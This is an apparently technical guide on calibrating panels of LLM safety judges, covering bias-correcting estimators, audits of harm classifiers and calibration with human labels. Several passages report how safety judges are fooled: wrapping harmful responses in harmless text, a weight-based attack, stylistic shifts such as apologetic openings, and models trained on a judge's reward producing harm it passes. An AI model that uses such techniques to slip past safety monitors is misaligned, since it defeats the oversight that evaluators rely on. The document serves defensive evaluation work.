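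The printed objective also reverses the regression, which is an easy mistake to make with LLM judges. It predicts the truth from the forecast, while the model and the estimator both need the forecast predicted from the truth. Judge F has a slope of exactly 1, but regressing the true scores on F's scores would give a slope of 9/(9 + 4) = 0.69. Predictions from a noisy score have to stay closer to the mean, so this second slope depends on F's noise and the spread of the true scores as well as on F's slope.

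To use the estimator, an evaluator should therefore regress each judge's scores on the human labels. Regressing the labels on the scores is a sound way to correct a single judge, but each prediction then includes the prior, so averaging the predictions of several judges counts the prior once per judge. For D, E and F, the single-judge predictions are 5.70, 6.30 and 4.38. Their average of 5.46 is just below the threshold of 5.5, while the estimator's 5.99 is above it.

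### The flu and earnings tests

Nagpal and colleagues tested the latent-group model on influenza and earnings forecasts. For influenza, they estimated the national percentage of influenza-like illness from three forecasting systems' weekly predictions for ten large American states. They used data from 2015 to 2019, with 2018 for validation and 2019 for testing. For earnings, they used forecasts of earnings per share for the 200 companies followed by the most analysts, about 142 per company. They trained on 2000 to 2012, validated on 2012 to 2014 and tested on 2014 to 2019.

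The model's baselines were the simple average and three other methods. Accuracy weighting makes each forecaster's weight inversely proportional to its past mean squared error but doesn't correct any offset. Regression predicts the truth from each forecast and averages the predictions. The one-group Bayesian estimator is the latent-group model with K = 1, so it applies the same correction to every forecaster. RMSE in the table is root-mean-square error.

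| Method | Flu, RMSE | Flu, mean absolute error | Earnings one year ahead, RMSE | Earnings two years ahead, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.3303 | 0.2085 | 0.7090 | 1.6227 |
| Accuracy weighting | 0.3384 | 0.1932 | 0.7288 | 1.6187 |
| Regression | 0.3618 | 0.2181 | 0.7266 | 1.7268 |
| One-group Bayesian | 0.3278 | 0.2046 | 0.7077 | 1.5877 |
| Latent groups | 0.3255 | 0.2039 | 0.7065 | 1.5825 |

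The latent-group model has the lowest RMSE in all three tasks, but it beats the simple average by only 1.5% for flu, 0.4% for earnings one year ahead and 2.5% for earnings two years ahead. The one-group version achieves just over half of that gain in the first two tasks and 87% of it in the third. When Nagpal and colleagues weighted all companies equally instead, the one-group version was slightly ahead on two-year forecasts. So most of the benefit came from applying a single correction to everyone, and distinguishing good forecasters from bad ones added little.

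Accuracy weighting reduced the two-year error by 0.2%, which Nagpal and colleagues don't consider significant, and increased the RMSE in the other two tasks. However, it had the lowest mean absolute error of any method on flu. RMSE weights large errors more heavily, so accuracy weighting probably did better in most weeks and worse in a few weeks with large errors.

Regression greatly reduced the error on the training data but did worse than the average on the test data in every task. Nagpal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A change in the forecasters' errors between the training and test years could produce the same pattern.

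The intervals around these results look too narrow. Nagpal and colleagues report a 95% interval of ±0.001 for the simple average's flu RMSE, but the test year contains only about 52 weeks. With 52 independent, normally distributed errors, the interval would be roughly ±0.06, which is more than ten times the latent-group model's lead. All the methods are tested on the same weeks, so a week-by-week comparison could still reveal a reliable difference, but the tables don't include that comparison.

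The results also changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, the one-group baseline had an RMSE of 1.57 on one-year earnings, more than twice the simple average's 0.71. In the later version, it was slightly better than the average. The latent-group model's lead on that task shrank from 1.4% to 0.4%. Overall, the forecasting evidence supports a modest gain from correcting systematic errors, but we can infer little from it about the size of the gain for LLM judges, whose offsets may differ much more.

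### Assumptions that an LLM panel may break

Nagpal and colleagues acknowledge that their model corrects only linear distortions. A judge's scores might follow the true score closely in the middle of the scale but flatten out near the ends, and no offset and slope can correct that.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the error from such a distortion in a single synthetic judge. He treated GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, as the truth. He generated the judge's scores by shifting, compressing and bending those ratings, adding a bonus for some wordy answers, and adding noise. A linear correction fitted to 100 labelled answers cut the mean absolute error from 0.738 to 0.356, and using 1,500 labels didn't reduce it further (0.359). A neural network, which can fit curves, reached 0.340 with 100 labels and 0.320 with 1,500.

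The linear correction therefore removed about half of the error, and the curvature it couldn't fit added only about 0.04 to the error. This is encouraging, but Morandi chose the amount of curvature, and most of the original error was a constant offset of about 0.7, which is the easiest kind to correct.

The assumption of normally distributed scores is more obviously false. Judges often use only a few whole-number scores, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that one judge may use all five values of a five-point scale while another effectively uses three. If a judge never scores below 3, its scores can't separate a mildly bad response from a very bad one. Ordinal models such as *AGORA* (2026) replace the straight line with a separate set of cut-offs for each judge.

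For scores between 0 and 1, one remedy is to use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) did this in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* for panels of LLM judges that choose between two answers. They modelled each judge's log-odds as the sum of an offset, a hidden preference multiplied by a slope, and noise. Each judge had its own noise variance, and extra terms accounted for changes such as swapping the order of the answers. Their model is very close to the one behind the Bayesian estimator.

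They used it to predict which majority votes were wrong, not to replace the vote. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the majority of a 17-judge panel was wrong 34% of the time. In the half of the comparisons that their method rated least risky, the majority was wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 22.2% in the half rated least risky by the best of four simpler methods. The model's parameters evidently carry some useful information about LLM judges, though the risk score combines several signals. The result doesn't show that merging the judges' verdicts with the formula would be more accurate than a vote.

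The normality assumption also makes the estimator vulnerable to failed grades. Suppose a parser records judge D's 6 as 0. The simple average falls from 5.17 to 3.17, while the estimator falls further, from 5.99 to 2.99, because D has half the weight. The estimator's stated standard deviation stays at 0.71, even though the corrected scores are now 0, 6.9 and 5. Disagreement between the judges never increases it, because the posterior variance formula doesn't include the scores.

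A simple check catches this case. It squares the difference between each judge's actual score and the score that the estimate predicts, then divides by that judge's noise variance. For three judges that fit the model, the results should add up to about 2. Here they add up to 19.6, which is a good reason to send the response to a person. Another option is to replace the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which gives extreme errors a higher probability. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, an older paper on combining people's opinions about an uncertain quantity, recommends this. With suitable t-distributions, a score far from all the others loses most of its influence, but the estimate no longer has a simple closed-form formula.

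The estimator also assumes that a judge's noise is the same on every response. Morandi designed a synthetic judge to imitate documented patterns, and its noise standard deviation rises from 0.30 in the middle of the scale to 0.66 at either end. Using a single σ for such a judge gives it too much weight on the most harmful responses and understates the uncertainty there, which is a problem for safety evaluations.

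Independence between judges probably matters most. *CARE* (2026) models hidden factors, such as verbosity or formality, that push many LLM judges' scores in the same direction. The Bayesian formula counts each judge as separate evidence, so a shared error has the same effect as agreement about the truth. Suppose that D, E and F share an error that shifts all their corrected scores together, with a standard deviation of 1. The estimator's reported uncertainty is still 0.71, but its typical error is 1.18. More elaborate weights can allow for correlated errors if the evaluator knows the correlations. Grades alone aren't enough, since *VoirDire* (2026) shows that they don't reveal whether the judges agree because of the content or because of something irrelevant such as length.

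Finally, the forecasting model learns from past true values, which are free because companies eventually report their earnings. Nobody publishes the true harmfulness of a chatbot's reply. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls a human-labelled calibration set essential because it makes bias correction possible. Ba and colleagues fit their model without labels, but the hidden preference it estimates is the panel's consensus, so the model treats any offset that all the judges share as part of the true value.

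## Checking each judge on the content it will grade

The formulas above need an offset, a slope and a noise variance for each judge, and these values change with the material the judge grades. Before estimating anything, an evaluator should therefore check how each judge performs on the harm categories, responding models, elicitation methods, languages and writing styles in the evaluation.

### The same judge in two audits

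The HarmBench classifier is a 13-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether a response carries out a harmful request. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared its decisions with human majority labels on 596 responses that HarmBench's developers assembled to validate it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used different harmful requests and compared the classifier with one human annotator on 1,040 responses from two small Llama models under an automated attack. Both audits also covered other judges.

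| Judge | Audit | Harmless responses flagged (offset) | Harmful responses caught (offset + slope) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| HarmBench classifier | Wan and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Gao | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gao | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gao | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Wan and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
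| OpenAI Moderation | Wan and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Gao reports that the classifier's precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) was 0.835 and its recall (the share of harmful responses that it flags) was 0.974. The offsets in the table follow from these figures and the 270 harmful responses in the set.

The classifier caught nearly all the harmful responses in one audit and little more than half in a second. Some of this gap is probably due to different definitions of harm. At least 14 of its 21 misses in the second audit were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews, and people disagree about when a clumsy fake news story is harmful.

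Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. The classifier matched the human label on 90% of responses in the first audit and 97% in the second. The second figure is high because only 48 of the 1,040 responses were harmful, so a judge that flagged nothing would have been right 95% of the time.

The three general-purpose models in Gao's audit had high precision (0.81 to 0.94) but recall between 0.06 and 0.65. Gao didn't tune the prompt, compressed the models to 4 bits and showed them only the first 512 tokens of each response, so a better set-up might improve these results. In this set-up, a majority vote would catch at most 23% of the 270 harmful responses, while Phi alone caught 65%. Any majority would have to include at least one of the two Qwen models, which together flagged at most 63 of the harmful responses.

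### Contested responses to attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Leo Schwinn and colleagues, is the largest of these audits. They put 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen 3 32B), both directly and through four automated attacks. Human labellers graded 6,642 responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95%.

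Every one of the 6,642 responses had already received a "harmful" verdict from another judge, StrongREJECT. The human labellers agreed with that verdict for only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts fit its statement that low scores were the most common.)

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 of the responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of attack and model, so random guessing would be 50% accurate on average. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption.

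Accuracy varied with the attack, the responding model, the harm category and the individual request, and the effect of an attack depended on the model. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests, but 58% of the larger Gemma's. Small models' responses were slightly harder to judge overall. Keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best raised average accuracy to 70%, though part of any such gain comes from using the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement.

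Moving the threshold between "harmful" and "harmless" would not have made these judges reliable. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful response gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These figures determine the judge's weight in the Bayesian estimator. If the noise is the same for harmful and harmless responses, an AUROC of 0.5 means a slope of zero, so the judge should get no weight. With normally distributed noise, an AUROC of 0.64 means the average scores of harmful and harmless responses are about half a noise standard deviation apart. It would take about 15 such judges with independent errors to match one judge with an AUROC of 0.92.

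Averaging the judges' scores produced no clear correlation with the human ratings, and the judges' errors were far from independent. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When exactly one of the other three judges was right about a response, the remaining judge was right only 34% to 45% of the time. A simple average fails on these responses, and the Bayesian estimator could do little better with judges whose slopes are close to zero.

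However, "coin flip" describes performance on contested responses, and most responses in a safety evaluation are easier. In the audit by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted another 10, so they disagreed only on the other 112. The filter in *A Coin Flip for Safety* removed most of the easy refusals, along with any harmful responses that StrongREJECT had missed, so its audit can't show how often the four judges miss harm across a whole evaluation. Its labellers also graded willingness to comply rather than whether the instructions would work, which may not match what each judge's developers trained it to detect.

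The method of eliciting responses also matters because even a tiny offset can become important over many attempts. One of the four attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps a response that a judge flags. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, independently each time, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless responses. In one comparison, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

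### Harm categories

OpenAI's moderation classifier erred in opposite directions in different categories. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses in the audit by Wan and colleagues were responses to misinformation requests. It also wrongly flagged 34 responses from Llama 3, of which 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or other weapons. The classifier receives only the response, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous. Its slope was therefore low on misinformation and its offset was high on weapons, so a single correction for all content would be wrong for both.

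Judges differ about what counts as safe in regulated advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compared six judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Command A. They graded 300 English responses involving regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and 56 involving violence, crime and other overt harms. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa for more than two raters and is unrelated to the slope α.

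The judges' agreement on whether a response was safe, measured by alpha, was 0.60 for overt harm and −0.04 for advice and decisions, where zero means no more agreement than chance. Haiku had an offset specific to that judge and to the advice and decisions category. It rated most of those responses unsafe because, according to its explanations, a language model shouldn't give such advice at all.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether Haiku or the other judges were right. It does show why consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. GPT-4o mini gave every advice response the same safety verdict in all six languages tested, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent but didn't help identify which responses were worse. It had also written all the responses, which may have made it more lenient.

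### The model that wrote the response

*CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, compared three judges with human labels on the same 130 scenarios, each played out with three companion models.

| Companion model | Dialogues unsafe by human label | GPT-4o, kappa | Claude Sonnet 5, kappa | Gemini 3.8 Flash, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
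| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

GPT-4o looks like a good judge when the companion is GPT-4o mini and a useless one when the companion is Gemini 3.8 Flash. But only about six of the Gemini dialogues were unsafe, so one or two verdicts can change the kappas for those dialogues a lot. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged about two of its own dialogues, roughly four fewer than were unsafe. This could be bias towards its own output, though a difference of four dialogues is too small to tell.

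A larger sample shows a milder version of the same pattern. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o graded the harmfulness of 400 outputs from AI agents. Its kappa with a human annotator was 0.74 overall. Kappa was between 0.82 and 1.00 on outputs from five of seven open models, but agreement was only moderate on outputs from the other two. GPT-4o agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often (92%) than with the human (86%), so agreement between the two judges would have overstated GPT-4o's accuracy.

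Weak models can be hard to judge because their output is poor. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared GPT-based and Llama-based labels for responses from 16 small models. The two judges agreed on 75% of HarmBench responses, mostly the clear-cut ones. They disagreed on garbled or low-quality output, often enough to make the ranking of the models unstable. If an evaluation compares a small model with a large one, a judge's extra noise on the small model's responses can be mistaken for a difference in safety.

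### Language and style

Results on language are mixed, so an evaluator can't assume either that a judge will work in another language or that it will fail. For overt harm, the six judges' agreement about safety fell from an alpha of 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu, but it was 0.61 in French. Those responses were machine translations, so translation errors may explain some of the drop. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found that a Claude judge's reliability was stable across English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, with a kappa of 0.86 against a human on 185 responses.

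Wording that has no bearing on harm can also change judges' verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites two studies that show this. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found in one experiment that an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Eiras and colleagues (2025) found that small changes of style could substantially increase the share of harmful responses that safety judges miss. Some AI systems apologise much more than others, so this kind of error can favour one system throughout an evaluation.

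Paraphrasing has a smaller effect. When GPT-4o mini rewrote regulated-advice responses in ten ways, for example more formally or with the conclusion first, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on versions of the same response agreed 78% of the time, and Haiku's agreed 85% of the time. Some of the rewrites made the advice firmer or more cautious, which could reasonably change a verdict, so not all of the disagreement is error.

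People can also exploit these weaknesses deliberately. Gao took harmful responses that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them. When general-purpose models were judging, at least one addition reversed the verdict for 57% to 100% of the responses, depending on the model, compared with only 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier. A different attack, which used the classifier's published weights, reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two annotators confirmed that all 80 responses in a sample of the altered ones were still harmful.

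So in a panel, a judge's measured slope applies only while nobody is trying to fool that judge. If the system under test has learned from a judge's verdicts, that judge needs a new audit on the system's current output.

### The judge's own definition of harm

A judge's offset only has meaning relative to a definition of harm, and the obvious way to give the judge a definition is to put it in the prompt. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Command A, Llama Guard and Nemotron's safety guard. In most of the tests, the judges graded users' requests rather than responses, but the results for responses were similar.

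Removing the definition changed the judges' accuracy by at most about two percentage points, which suggests that they were already applying a similar definition from their training. The researchers then changed the definition so that in one version any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe, and in another even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe. On a multilingual set of requests, over 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did.

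The judges had mostly understood the instructions. When the researchers kept the same rules but called the two classes "1" and "2", without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most of the 13 judges also made no mistakes under an absurd policy that prohibited only ball sports. The exceptions were the Claude models and Tiny Aya, which got 15% to 45% wrong on requests that were harmful but didn't mention sports.

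If an evaluator's policy differs from the usual one, all the judges' scores may therefore be off in the same direction, and averaging won't correct this. Human labels reveal the shared error only if the labellers apply the evaluator's policy. Neutral class names might reduce it, but Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are also more vulnerable to wrong or irrelevant information.

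Supplying knowledge that a judge lacks is easier than changing its fixed definition. On 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06. Explanations did not consistently help on requests that depended on regional knowledge, probably because most of the judges already had that knowledge.

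### Repeating the same judgement

Some of a judge's noise comes from giving different verdicts when it grades the same response more than once. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes an evaluation tool called aisev, which calls its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider uses its default of 1.0. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found that verdicts on individual borderline responses disagreed up to about half the time over 20 runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement, but across 690 calls, one or two of seven borderline responses still got different verdicts, even with settings that forced the model to choose its most probable next token. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting.

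The likely cause is that providers process many users' requests in batches, and a change in the batch can slightly change the calculation. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of an open-weight model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. With software that removes the effect of batching, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The amount of variation differs between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) found that the standard deviation of a judge's repeated numerical scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the judge's average scores ranked the responses equally well at both settings.

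Rerunning a judge and averaging its scores reduces this noise but doesn't change the judge's offset. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the severity of 11 judges in essay grading, and the average shift between temperatures of 0 and 0.7 was at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale for any judge. Averaging also doesn't remove noise that recurs on every run. Suppose a judge's total noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, and its scores for the same response vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging five runs reduces the total only from 0.15 to 0.143. An evaluator can measure run-to-run variation by grading a few dozen responses several times. These should include borderline responses, because clear refusals will make any judge look stable.

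RAND, an American research institute, has released a free tool that automates several of these checks. It creates altered versions of responses and compares the judge's verdicts with the expected ones (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026, *Judge Reliability Harness*). One test rewrites a response so that the correct verdict reverses, which shows whether the judge's slope is high enough to detect the change. Other tests change only the layout, wording or length, which should not affect the score. Another submits exact duplicates. The tool can also alter Inspect's records of AI agents' actions, and a person can review each alteration before the judge sees it.

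Dev and colleagues tried the tool on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but used Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Sonnet for agent records. No judge was reliable on everything. On HarmBench and on student essays, layout changes such as extra spaces and blank lines reduced reliability more than paraphrases did. On agent records edited to contain a violation, Opus gave the expected verdict for 11 of 16, and each of the other judges did for 14. With only 10 to 16 original items per benchmark, these results are too imprecise to rank the judges. The tool is more useful for finding a judge's weaknesses than for estimating its parameters, because artificial alterations may not resemble the responses in a real evaluation.

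### Newer judges

Most of the judges in the large audits are small or old. More recent models generally agree better with people, at least when they have a detailed rubric:

- *BARC-Bench* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to decide whether AI agents had taken unsafe actions. It matched the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 attempts, while pairs of reviewers agreed with each other 93% of the time. The reviewers saw the judge's verdicts, which may have pulled their answers towards it.
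- *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI that acts in physical environments, reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.97 between the human consensus and two judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-5 did better still.
- In *ScopeBench* (2026), which concerns cultural norms, GPT-5.5's overall kappa with human labels was 0.72, close to the 0.78 between two people. It was 0.80 for harmful responses but 0.62 for evasive ones.

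None of these tests focuses on contested responses to attacks, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, comes closer, and its results are less encouraging. It examined Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one. Llama Guard 3 also confidently missed 15 of those 30, and another safety classifier, WildGuard, missed 16. Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three if its errors were independent of Jev's.

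The researchers then trained models with Jev's scores as the reward and had people label some of the responses. They found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. None of the LLM judges they tried on these ten, including frontier models, caught more than one. The ten were selected because Jev got them wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often these judges miss harm in general. But they suggest that adding a frontier model to a panel won't necessarily catch the harmful responses that the other judges miss.

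### The audit table

The audit should produce a table of offsets, slopes and noise for each judge and category. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) provide a good starting point in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test by the research organisation FAR.AI of safeguards against chemical, biological and other severe misuse. They graded responses with three GPT-5.4-mini prompts, for compliance, relevance and specific harmful content, and counted an attack as successful only if the response passed all three. Together, the prompts act as a single yes/no judge. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses, and the values below are calculated from the counts they published.

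| Harm category | Human labels: harmless / harmful | Offset | Slope | Noise (standard deviation), harmless / harmful | Harmful responses caught (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 / 60 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 / 0.47 | 54–77% |
| Chemical | 66 / 42 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.26 / 0.39 | 67–90% |
| Cyber | 92 / 44 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 / 0.32 | 76–95% |
| Explosives | 85 / 52 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.11 / 0.44 | 60–83% |
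| Radiological and nuclear | 91 / 48 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.42 | 63–87% |

The noise column has two values because a yes/no judge's noise depends on its error rate, which differs between harmless and harmful responses. For a judge that gives graded scores, one value per category and a check on whether the noise grows at the ends of the scale are usually enough to start with.

The judge flagged none of the 20 harmless biology responses, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 16%. This result doesn't justify entering a noise variance of zero into the Bayesian formula, which would give the judge infinite weight.

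Even the differences between categories are uncertain. The judge missed a third of the harmful biology responses and only 11% of the cyber ones, but a chi-squared test across all five categories gives a p-value of about 0.11. With around 50 harmful responses per category, an evaluator can spot a very bad category but can't measure ordinary differences well. (Partial pooling, which comes later, is one answer to this.)

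A judge's measured miss rate also depends on which responses are labelled. For the two models that produced nearly all the harmful responses, Timm and colleagues labelled roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. The judge missed 24% of the harmful responses in that sample. If it flags only 20% of these models' responses in the full test, each unflagged response should count four times as much as a flagged one, and the same counts imply that the judge misses about 54%. An evaluator should either label a random sample within each category or weight the labelled responses to match the full set.

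The researchers also relabelled the 84 responses on which the judge disagreed with the first human label, without showing reviewers either verdict. This reversed 18 of the human labels, all in the judge's favour because only disagreements were rechecked. A fairer check would also include some responses on which the judge and human had agreed.

Each judge needs its own version of this table, based on the same labelled responses so that the evaluator can later see which errors the judges share. The table should also have rows for the responding model, elicitation method, language and style wherever these vary in the evaluation, and the evaluator should record with it the judge's run-to-run variation, prompt and exact version. If a provider updates a judge, the evaluator can reuse the human labels and rerun only the judge. When Jev changed version, Lee and colleagues did this on 4,324 test items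 for 14 cents.

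## Estimating the judges' parameters from human labels

The most direct way to estimate each judge's offset, slope and noise variance is to have people grade some of the responses the judges scored. A few dozen labels are usually enough to correct a panel's overall offset, but estimating slopes, noise variances and separate values for each harm category takes many more.

### The procedure

1. Draw the calibration set at random from the responses that the panel will grade. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states the condition precisely: whether a response gets a human label must not depend on the judge's verdict or on what the human label would be.
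2. Have people label these responses on the judges' scale, using the evaluator's own definition of harm and without seeing the judges' scores. Two people should label at least some of them independently.
3. Have every judge grade the same responses.
4. For each judge, fit a straight line that predicts the judge's scores from the human labels.

With N labelled responses, the line gives all three parameters:

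slope α = covariance of labels and scores / variance of labels

offset β = mean score − α × mean label

noise variance σ² = sum of squared residuals / (N − 2)

For example, suppose people label five responses 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and judge E from the earlier example scores them 1.5, 2.0, 4.6, 5.2 and 7.7. The fitted slope is 0.78 and the offset is 1.08, close to E's true values of 0.8 and 1. The estimated noise standard deviation is 0.63 instead of the true value of 1, because five responses are far too few to estimate noise reliably.

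Severe harm is rare in a random sample, so evaluators may want to label extra responses. Choosing these by attack or type of request is safer than choosing those with the most extreme scores. A judge's noise helps push responses to the extremes, so selecting them by score would make the fitted slope too steep. An evaluator who does choose by score needs to reweight the labelled responses to match the full set.

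### Errors in the human labels

Careful labellers still make mistakes, and even random mistakes distort the fit. Suppose the true scores have variance V and the labels have random errors with variance v. The fitted slope is then too small by a factor of

r = V / (V + v)

which statisticians call the reliability of the labels. Take judge D, with a slope of 1, an offset of 0 and a noise variance of 1. If the true scores have mean 3 and variance 9, and the label errors have variance 1, then r is 0.9. The regression gives D a slope of 0.9, an offset of 0.3 and a noise variance of 1.9.

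Dividing by a slope that is too small spreads the corrected scores too widely, so a response with a true score of 9 gets 9.67 on average. The weights also become too equal, because the same label errors inflate every judge's apparent noise. The precisions for judges D, E and F should be in the ratio 1 : 0.64 : 0.25, but the fitted ratio is 1 : 0.77 : 0.39.

Labels from two people on the same items can correct the shrinkage. If the two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, the correlation between their labels estimates r, and dividing the fitted slope by r gives a corrected estimate of α. The offset is then the mean score minus α times the mean label, and the noise variance is the variance of the judge's scores minus α² times the covariance of the two people's labels. This method does not detect mistakes that both labellers make, such as a shared misreading of the harm policy.

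With yes/no labels, a few mistakes can greatly distort the estimates when harm is rare. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful and labellers catch them all, but also mark 2% of the harmless ones as harmful. Then only 72% of the responses labelled harmful really are, so every judge's measured slope is 28% too low. Checking each "harmful" label a second time would remove most of this error with little extra labelling.

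### When correcting the offset pays

Estimating an offset adds some error of its own, so the correction helps only if the offset is large enough. Take J judges with slopes of 1, independent noise of variance σ² and a mean offset of b. As shown earlier, the plain average has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/J. To correct the offset, the evaluator subtracts the average gap between the panel's scores and the labels on N labelled responses. With perfect labels, the noise in this estimated gap has variance σ²/(JN). The corrected average therefore has an expected squared error of

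σ²/J + σ²/(JN)

The correction reduces error when b² is greater than σ²/(JN). For σ = 1, J = 5 and N = 50, the mean offset b must be above about 0.06.

If the labels have errors of variance v, the threshold for b² rises to (σ²/J + v)/N. For five judges with σ = 1, the smallest mean offset worth correcting is:

| Human labels | Perfect labels | Label error variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
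| 50 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Real offsets can easily be larger than this. The 16 models that Acharya and colleagues tested overrated honesty by an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale. If the noise were about one point, that offset would exceed every threshold in the table.

Offset correction matters most for reported averages and rates. With a mean offset of 0.2 and 50 perfect labels, it cuts the typical error on a single response only from 0.49 to 0.45, because most of that error is noise. Averaging the scores of 1,000 responses removes nearly all the noise, and correction then cuts the typical error from 0.20 to 0.06.

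In the synthetic test by Morandi, 100 labels were enough to bring the judge's mean within 0.08 of the reference. Morandi puts the point where further labels stop helping a linear correction at roughly 30 to 50. (He regressed the reference on the judge's scores, which is the reverse of the direction the estimator needs.)

A correct average doesn't prove that a judge is useful. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings of AI output. Fitting an increasing curve from scores to ratings cut the mean error to 0.003 or less for every judge set-up with nearly complete data. But when the study used the corrected scores to estimate the share of responses rated 7 or more, the median error was 10.7 percentage points, because corrected scores cluster around the mean and too few reach 7. Directly calibrating the probability of a rating of 7 or more cut the error to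 0.1 points or less, but a constant that ignored the judges did about as well. Evaluators should therefore also check whether the corrected scores predict which responses are worse.

### Slopes, variances and categories

An error in the slope grows with distance from the average response. For a single judge with a true slope near 1, the error that the fitted line adds to a corrected score has a variance of about

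(σ²/N) × [1 + (θ − mean label)² / variance of labels]

With σ = 1, 50 labels, a mean label of 3 and a label standard deviation of 3, the added error is about 0.14 at θ = 3 and 0.32 at θ = 9. If nearly all the labelled responses are mild, so that the labels' standard deviation is only 1, the added error at θ = 9 rises to 0.86. The fit is therefore least accurate for severe responses, unless the calibration set contains some.

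Morandi also suggests that if the slope is probably below about 0.3 on his scale, the evaluator should fix the judge's prompt rather than keep trying to correct its scores.

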